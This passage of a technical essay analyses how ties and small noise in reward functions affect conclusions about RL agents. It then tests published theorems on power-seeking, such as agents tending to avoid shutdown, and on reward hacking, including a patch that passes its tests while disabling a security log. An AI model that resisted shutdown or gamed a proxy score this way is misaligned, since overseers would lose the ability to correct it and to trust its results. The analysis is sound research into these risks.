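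- **A random bonus for each complete path.** If the bonuses are independent and have the same distribution, each of the 70 shortest paths is equally likely to win. The winner crosses the mud with probability 30/70, or about 43%.
- **One random bonus for every move right and another for every move down.** Each shortest path has four moves of each kind, but discounting makes earlier bonuses count for more. The best path therefore makes all four moves with the higher bonus first, which takes it around the edge of the grid. It never crosses the mud.

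Both methods leave a single best path with probability 1, and the probabilities of 43% and 0 stay the same however small the noise is. Those two figures come from how the developer added the noise, not from the goal.

Other conclusions don't depend on the noise. As with tie-breaking bonuses, small enough noise can't make a worse policy optimal. On the grid, changes of up to 0.021 per step in either direction are too small to do so.

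| Conclusion | With the goal reward alone | With small, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the goal in eight steps | True of every optimal path | Still true of every optimal path |
| Only one path is optimal | False | True with probability 1 |
| The agent avoids the mud | True of 40 of the 70 optimal paths | Depends on the noise |

When rewards are on state-action pairs, a conclusion about which deterministic policy the agent follows survives every small enough perturbation if and only if it holds for every deterministic policy that was originally optimal. If it fails for one of them, Batra's method of adding a small bonus to that policy's actions makes that policy the only optimal one, and the conclusion no longer holds.

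With rewards on states, this bonus isn't available, and a conclusion can require some noise in the rewards, though almost any noise will do. Suppose an agent can stay at A or B or move between them, and both give a reward of 1. Alternating forever is optimal, so we can't conclude that the agent settles in one state. After almost any change to the two rewards, though, the only optimal behaviour is to settle in the state with the higher reward.

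### The same test in game theory

Game theorists have a demanding version of this test. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Pahl and Pimienta, 2025) studies *hyperstable* sets of equilibria, a concept Kohlberg and Mertens introduced in 1986. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For a set of equilibria to be hyperstable, the game must still have an equilibrium close to the set after any small enough change to the payoffs. The same must hold if we first add strategies that only duplicate existing ones or mixtures of them.

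In one of Pahl and Pimienta's examples, player 1 can stay out of a market, which gives each player a payoff of 2. If player 1 enters, both players choose between two options at the same time. Matching on one option gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1, matching on the other reverses these payoffs, and a mismatch gives both players nothing. Staying out is an equilibrium choice if player 2 would choose its own favourite option often enough. Small changes to the payoffs of the game as written don't remove this outcome. But Pahl and Pimienta show that small changes can remove it once suitable duplicate strategies are added, so it isn't hyperstable. The outcome where player 1 enters and both players choose player 1's favourite option is hyperstable.

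The requirement to consider duplicates is useful for rewards too. A developer can add noise in different places depending on how the task is described. In the grid, for example, one method perturbed paths and the other perturbed moves. A conclusion about the task is unreliable if it holds for only one description.

### How noise removes meaningful ties

Research on linear programming offers a precedent for the trouble with noise. The simplex method solves a linear program by moving between corners of the region that satisfies the constraints. It is fast in practice but can take exponentially many steps in the worst case. To explain this, Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, added a little Gaussian noise to the constraints of an arbitrary linear program and averaged the running time over the noise. They proved that for one version of the method, this average grows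 only polynomially with the size of the program and the inverse of the noise level.

Their noise does not change the objective, but it can still break ties, as unequal slip probabilities did in the maze. In a section on degeneracy, they concede that their model excludes degenerate programs, including those with several tied optima. They ask for a kind of noise that would "preserve meaningful degeneracies" and expect that their analysis could cover tied optima.

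They also suggest *zero-preserving* noise, which changes only entries that aren't already zero. Later results for this kind of noise are mixed:

- *Smoothed Analysis of the Condition Numbers and Growth Factors of Matrices* gives a positive result for symmetric matrices. If the noise affects only the diagonal and the non-zero entries, two measures of numerical difficulty behave much as they do when noise affects every entry.
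- *Improved Smoothed Analysis of Multiobjective Optimization* (2011) extends a bound on the number of Pareto-optimal solutions (those that can't improve on one objective without losing on another) to objectives with some coefficients fixed at zero.
- Dunagan, Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Renegar's Condition Number for Linear Programming*, show that their main bound fails. In their counterexample, an exponentially small change to a single zero entry makes the program impossible to satisfy, and zero-preserving noise never touches that entry. They leave open whether their results hold for noise that preserves other properties, such as whether a program has a solution.

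Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, make an objection much like the one about binary rewards. In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, but the noise in the original smoothed model makes every entry non-zero, so sparse programs have measure zero in that model. If the noise leaves zeros unchanged, one standard version of the simplex method still takes exponentially many steps on a well-known worst case. They add that nobody has proposed another smoothed model for sparse programs.

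Entries that look random can also be related in ways that independent noise destroys. Bach and colleagues cite a standard test program that has a constraint with many coefficients such as −15.79081 and −8.598819. Changing each coefficient independently by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution miss the constraint's required value by an average of 150%. Shaped rewards can likewise contain ties that are hard to see because the numbers look arbitrary.

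Bach and colleagues model noise that the software really adds. Developers of two commercial solvers confirmed that all their simplex codes use random perturbations, which start at about the size of the error the solver tolerates, typically around one millionth. The model includes similar perturbations but leaves the table of constraint coefficients unchanged, so the result covers sparse programs. They prove that the expected number of steps is polynomial if the program is suitably scaled. Because the noise is part of the solution method, the result doesn't require the original problem to be random.

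Adding zero-preserving noise to rewards keeps some ties and breaks others. On the grid with one goal, it changes only the size of the goal's reward, so all 65,536 policies remain optimal. In the T-shaped maze with two equal prizes, it changes each prize independently and breaks the tie. A developer who wants to keep both kinds of tie can add noise to the feature weights instead. If a single weight sets both prizes, they remain equal under any noise.

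### Weaker conditions for games with ties

Another way to repair a theorem is to replace "almost all" with a condition people can check in a particular case. Game theorists have done this for games in which players take turns and see all earlier moves. They traditionally assume that payoffs are generic, meaning no player gets the same payoff from two different endings. Many structured games violate this assumption, including any with more than two endings and only two possible payoffs. Apt and Simon describe two weaker conditions.

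A game has **no relevant ties** if, at every point where a player moves, that player gets a different payoff from each ending still possible. A player's payoffs from two endings can be equal if someone else's earlier move ruled one of them out. For example, suppose a manager assigns task X or task Y, and a contractor then does it well or badly. The contractor gets 1 for good work and 0 for bad work on either task. Depending on the quality of the work, the manager gets 4 or 2 for task X and 3 or 1 for task Y. The game isn't generic, because the contractor's binary payoffs repeat across tasks, but the contractor never chooses between two endings with the same payoff.

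This condition guarantees exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. In this game's equilibrium, the contractor always works well and the manager assigns task X. The condition is less helpful for a single agent. Every ending is still possible at the agent's first move, so its payoff must be different for each one, and the grid does not meet that requirement.

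**Transference of decision-maker indifference** allows two strategies to give a player the same payoff, given what the others do, only if everyone else's payoffs are also the same under both. Every two-player zero-sum game meets this condition because one player's payoff is always minus the other's. In noughts and crosses, for example, any two strategies that give one player a draw also give the opponent a draw. A game that meets the condition can have many subgame perfect equilibria, but each player's payoff is the same in all of them.

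The ultimatum game fails this condition. Player 1 proposes how to divide 100 points, and player 2 accepts or rejects the proposal. If player 2 rejects it, both get nothing. If player 1 asks for all 100, player 2 gets 0 either way, but player 1 gets 100 or 0 depending on the answer. With whole-number proposals, the game has two subgame perfect equilibria. Player 1 keeps all 100 points if player 2 would accept 0, and 99 if player 2 would reject 0.

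To apply the same idea to rewards, a developer only needs to check whether they care which policy the agent follows among those that tie for best. The ties on the grid are harmless if the developer doesn't care which of the 70 paths the agent takes, but some of them matter if the developer cares about the mud and the reward doesn't account for it.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features and everything the developer cares about depends only on the feature totals, then the earlier result implies that, for almost every weighting, the developer is indifferent among all the optimal policies.

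## Two published claims tested on practical rewards: power-seeking and reward hacking

The main theorems on power-seeking cover tied rewards but count them neither for nor against power-seeking. In the theory of reward hacking, by contrast, a proxy that is simpler than the true goal and still safe to optimise must contain ties.

### A vote among permuted rewards

Turner and colleagues compare two actions within an orbit, the set of all permutations of a reward function. They count the permutations for which the first action is optimal and the second is not, then those for which the second is optimal and the first is not. "Most" reward functions favour the first action if, in *every* orbit, the first count is at least as large as the second.

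An orbit satisfies this definition even if equal numbers of its rewards favor each action, or if none favors either. For example, the orbit of a constant reward contains only that reward, which favors neither action. When one action offers strictly more options, Turner and colleagues also prove that more rewards favor that action than the other in at least one orbit, but they don't prove this for every orbit.

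The proof assumes that the options after going right include a copy of the options after going left, meaning that some swap of states turns the left-hand options into right-hand ones. Applying this swap to a reward function that favors left gives one that favors right. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many favor right as favor left.

The argument pairs only rewards under which one option is strictly better, so ties don't affect it and the theorem has no exceptional set. Turner and colleagues point out that their results apply to single, known reward functions as well as to uncertain ones. The theorem applies to a sparse reward, but it describes that reward's orbit rather than the reward itself.

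### Eight states and one goal

Their main example has eight states. From the start state, the agent can shut down permanently, enter the left room or enter the right room. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, and the agent can't leave a room or return to its entrance. On the right, it can stay in either inner state or move between them. On the left, it can stay in the lower state, but from the upper state it must return to the lower one.

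Suppose the agent maximises its average reward per step over unlimited time, so that a single visit to a state does not affect the average. The table shows the best average it can get after each first move if one state gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0.

| State with the reward | Shut down | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, left entrance or right entrance (3 goals) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
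| Off | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left room, lower state | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left room, upper state | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Either inner state on the right (2 goals) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Avoiding shutdown wins by 4 votes to 1, with three abstentions, but going right and going left tie at 2 votes each. The right-hand room's advantage is that the agent can stay in either inner state. On the left, an agent whose goal is the upper state can visit it only every other step, but its average reward of 1/2 still beats the 0 it would get by going right, so left loses no votes.

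The advantage matters when there are more goals. Two states with a reward of 1 can be placed in 28 ways, of which 11 favor going right and 8 favor going left. For example, if the goals are the upper state on the left and an inner state on the right, left gives 1/2 and right gives 1.

A single penalty leads to many more ties. The next table compares three orbits, again for average reward.

| Reward | Avoid shutdown : shut down | Abstain | Right : left | Abstain |
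|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in one state | 4 : 1 | 3 | 2 : 2 | 4 |
| 1 in two states | 18 : 4 | 6 | 11 : 8 | 9 |
| −1 in one state | 1 : 0 | 7 | 1 : 0 | 7 |

When a reward function has only one penalty, the agent can usually avoid it whether or not it shuts down. Of the eight reward functions in this orbit, only the one that penalises shutdown itself favours avoiding shutdown, and the other seven favour neither option. The theorem is true for this orbit, but a developer who read "most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown" would expect more than one of the eight to do so.

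By contrast, if all eight states have different rewards, shutdown is the only optimal choice for between 20% and 25% of the permutations. It is always best if "off" has the highest reward of the five states where the agent can spend a lasting share of its time, which happens in a fifth of permutations. It can be best only if "off" has a higher reward than the three other states where the agent can stay, which happens in a quarter.

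Because of the abstentions, the agent's behaviour also depends on how it breaks ties. With a single goal, an agent that always breaks ties in favour of shutdown shuts down for four of the eight goals, while an agent that always breaks them the other way shuts down for only one.

### Discounting changes the count

If the agent discounts later rewards, a reward it collects on a single visit also matters. A goal at the left entrance then favors going left, and a goal at the right entrance favors going right. Six goals now favor avoiding shutdown and one favors shutdown. Left and right are still tied, now with three goals each.

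But the proof that most rewards favour avoiding shutdown covers only average reward. Thorstad writes that, in this example, most rewards favour right over left and left over shutdown at every discount rate. The first comparison is correct, but a single penalty of −1 is a counterexample to the second:

- If the penalty is in the off state, going left is optimal and shutting down is not.
- If it is at the left entrance or in the lower state on the left, shutting down is optimal and going left is not, because the agent can't go left without passing through both states.
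- In the other five states, the penalty leaves both actions optimal.

Shutdown therefore beats going left by 2 votes to 1 at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. A developer who trains an agent with discounted rewards can't assume that the result for average reward applies. Turner and colleagues leave for future work the connection between discounted and average reward at discount rates close to 1.

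### Do permutations tell us which rewards developers will write?

Thorstad objects that an agent maximises its own reward function, not permutations of it. In one of his examples, the agent values the off state at 3, both inner states on the left at 2, both inner states on the right at 1, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts down. Its reward function has 1,680 distinct permutations. Under average reward, 1,210 of them favour avoiding shutdown, 321 favour shutdown and 149 favour neither.

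Those 1,210 votes are a reason to worry about this agent only if it could easily have had one of the permuted reward functions. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values would make that person a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit one.

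Turner and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that developers may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, and usually try to write a good reward function. But they suggest that it may still be hard to specify a member that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The disagreement is about whether developers' mistakes resemble permutations. A permutation can move the reward for a finished task to an unrelated state, whereas a developer who forgets a side effect or rewards an imperfect measure of success leaves most of the reward where it was. Many permutations also produce rewards that the developer could not have written. The orbit count gives every permutation equal weight, so it isn't enough to determine how likely a harmful mistake is.

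### The number of states is partly a choice

Thorstad also asks what would happen if developers replaced the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states such as counting sheep. The agent could move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

With ten states in Dreamland and a single goal, average reward gives 10 votes for Dreamland, 4 for the two rooms and 3 abstentions. Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two options. They can accept that agents would tend to enter Dreamland, which would give developers an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally and treat them like a single off state, but then counting states was never a good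 guide to what agents would do.

The second option seems more plausible. A developer would probably give all ten states the same reward, since it doesn't matter which sheep the agent is counting. If the ten states must share one number, there is one single-goal reward for Dreamland instead of ten, and the count returns to 4 to 1 against it. This changes the set of rewards being counted but not the environment. An argument from the number of options therefore needs a reason to think the reward could distinguish between them.

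Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues define a state's power as a scaled average, over a range of reward functions, of how much reward the agent could collect after leaving it. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this power is 0.50 in the off state, 0.59 in the lower state on the left and 0.67 in either inner state on the right. An agent could have a lot of power in this sense and use it to help people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

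Even within the theory, optimal policies don't always seek power. In another of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first is optimal for only a third of rewards, because for the others it is a detour.

### Which environments have the right symmetry?

Critics in online discussions have questioned how many environments the theorems cover. One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. Turner and colleagues conclude from their result that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid dying immediately. The critics replied that if even one ghost moves at random, the agent may be unable to guarantee any particular final state by surviving. Dying immediately does guarantee one, so the options after surviving no longer contain an exact copy of that option.

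According to the paper itself, irregular randomness can make its symmetry condition hard to satisfy. Agents in such environments may still tend to avoid death, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, randomness can remove that tendency altogether.

Suppose an agent can shut down or continue, and continuing puts it permanently in state A or state B with equal probability. If one of the three states (shutdown, A or B) has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, continuing is better in two of the three cases. When the reward is in A or B, continuing has an expected average reward of 1/2, while shutting down gives 0. If the reward of 1 is replaced by a penalty of −1, shutting down is better in those same two cases, because continuing has an expected average reward of −1/2. Continuing can lead to more outcomes than shutting down, but it doesn't give the agent more options because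 the agent can't choose between those outcomes.

In Turner's defence, the sufficient condition is easier to meet when an agent must choose irreversibly between two separate regions. The theorem applies if one region's possible long-run behaviours include a copy of the other's. Shutdown is a natural example, since an agent that has shut down can't do anything else.

### Turner's later view

Turner has since changed his mind about what the theorems imply for trained systems. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument beyond optimal policies to other ways of making decisions, including some that involve learning. This version mainly requires that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's choice from one set of outcomes to another.

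In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that a trained agent will not primarily value reward itself. For example, rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the computations that led it to recognise and pick up trash. Turner now thinks the 2021 paper wrongly treated the reward function as the agent's goal, though he still stands by the mathematics.

Turner has also become more sceptical of the wider argument. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he argues that there is no good evidence that future language models would pose an existential risk without anyone directing them towards a large-scale task. He is more concerned about people building AI agents for large projects, competitive pressure to automate decisions, misuse by governments, and the concentration of power in opaque systems.

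### When a proxy can't mislead

A proxy is a reward that a developer uses in place of the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Improving a policy according to the proxy could then make it worse according to the true reward. An unhackable proxy never reverses the order of two policies, but it may still tie policies that the true reward ranks, or rank policies that the true reward ties.

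A constant proxy is unhackable but useless, and the paper calls it trivial. A *simplification* is more useful. It keeps every tie in the true reward, adds at least one more, and reverses none of its rankings.

The paper illustrates these definitions with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table lists the rewards in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Result |
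|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | Simplification: the proxy counts clean rooms and reverses nothing |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | Hackable: the proxy prefers attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) to the kitchen (3) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | Unhackable, but not a simplification, because it breaks a tie between attic and kitchen |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Hackable: the proxy prefers the attic to the bedroom and kitchen together |

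The first two rows have the same proxy and differ only in the true value of the kitchen, so a developer can't tell from the proxy alone whether it is a simplification.

Suppose there are finitely many policies and the true reward gives them all different values. Their visit distributions must then differ, so by the hyperplane argument almost every proxy also gives them all different values. Such a proxy either ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or reverses at least one pair. A simplification does neither, so every simplification lies in the negligible set of proxies for which a theorem about almost all proxies need not hold.

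The paper uses ties to show that non-trivial unhackable proxies exist. It gradually changes the true reward into its opposite, along a path that avoids constant rewards. Two policies must have equal values before they can swap places in the ranking. The first reward on the path that creates a new tie has not yet reversed any pair, so it is unhackable. This works if the policies' visit distributions don't all lie on one line. With only two policies, the condition fails, and any proxy that doesn't tie them either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

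### Four policies and one extra tie

The paper also works through an environment with two states, 0 and 1, where the agent can stay or switch at every step, so there are four deterministic policies. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and the discount rate is 0.5.

A proxy from the paper gives 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for moving from 0 to 1, 2 for moving from 1 to 0, and 1 for staying in state 1. Suppose the true rewards for the same four moves are 0, 4, 1 and 1.

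| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose state 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always stay | 1 | 1 |
| Always choose state 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Always switch | 5 | 5 |

The proxy gives the two worst policies the same value and otherwise keeps the true order, so it is a simplification. A developer who considers only these four policies can safely choose the one with the highest proxy value.

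The proxy can't be simplified any further without becoming constant. Under any reward, the four values satisfy

2 × (always 0) + 2 × (always 1) = 3 × (always stay) + (always switch).

If the two worst policies both have value x and the two best both have value y, the equation becomes 2x + 2y = 3x + y, so x = y and all four policies tie. The equation also rules out 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of the four policies. Each of the other 12 can be produced by some reward.

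In general, let D be the dimension of the smallest flat set that contains all the visit distributions, and let k be the number of independent ties already in the reward. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when k is at most D − 2. Here D = 2, so the true reward, which has no ties, has a non-trivial simplification, and the proxy, which has one tie, does not. The paper states this condition with the number of linearly independent visit distributions in place of D. That number is 3 in this example, which would wrongly imply that the proxy can be simplified again.

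### Randomness makes the same proxy hackable

The proxy stops being safe if the agent can act at random. Suppose the agent tosses a biased coin at the start, then either always switches (probability 5%) or always chooses state 0 (probability 95%). Always staying has a proxy value and a true value of 1. The random policy has a higher proxy value, 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, but a lower true value, 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.725.

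This happens with every non-trivial simplification if the agent can mix policies:

1. The proxy ties two policies, but the true reward prefers the first.
2. If the proxy prefers some third policy to both, mix a little of it into the second. The proxy now prefers this mixture to the first policy, but if the amount is small enough, the true reward still prefers the first policy.
3. If the tied policies have the highest proxy value, mix a little of a policy with a lower proxy value into the first policy instead. The proxy now prefers the second policy, but the true reward still prefers the mixture.

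*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves a more general result for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. If the true reward is not constant, any unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all the policies in the set exactly as the true reward does.

This is because, at any visit distribution in the open set, each reward has a hyperplane of equally good alternatives. If the two hyperplanes differ, moving in some direction between them raises one reward and lowers the other. Because the set is open, a small enough step in that direction stays inside it.

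A developer can't avoid this result by considering only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain open sets. The paper also gives an example of an infinite set of policies that contains no open set and still allows a simplification, so limits on what a model can represent may sometimes help.

### A pass/fail score for a graded goal

Suppose answers have a true quality between 0 and 1, and a checker passes every answer with a quality of at least 0.5. A passing answer is then always better than a failing one, and answers of equal quality get the same verdict. So when a developer compares single answers, the proxy verdict is a simplification of true quality as long as some answers with the same verdict differ in quality.

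The proxy is hackable when the developer compares models, because a model's score is an average. The table shows two models that produce different mixtures of answers.

| Model | Answers | Pass rate | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% have quality 1.0 and 10% have quality 0.4 | 90% | 0.94 |
| Second | All have quality 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 |

Training that replaces the first model with the second improves the pass rate but nearly halves the average quality. The same can happen with deterministic models if the developer averages over prompts. For example, on ten equally common prompts, the first model could give nine excellent answers and one failing answer, while the second gives ten barely acceptable ones.

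The possible damage in this example is still limited, because if a fraction p of answers pass, the average quality is at least 0.5p. A model that always passes therefore has an average quality of at least 0.5. "Hackable" means only that a harmful improvement exists, not that training will find one or that the harm will be large. The paper says its definition may be too strict for this reason, and suggests ignoring reversals with a small true loss. It also cites an experimental study in which optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

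The limit on the damage disappears if the checker misses something important. Suppose one patch passes its tests but switches off a security log, while another fails its tests but leaves the log on, and the first patch is worse overall. The proxy then reverses the true order of the two patches, so it is hackable even without averaging. Before relying on a pass/fail score, a developer should look for a failing answer that is better than a passing one.
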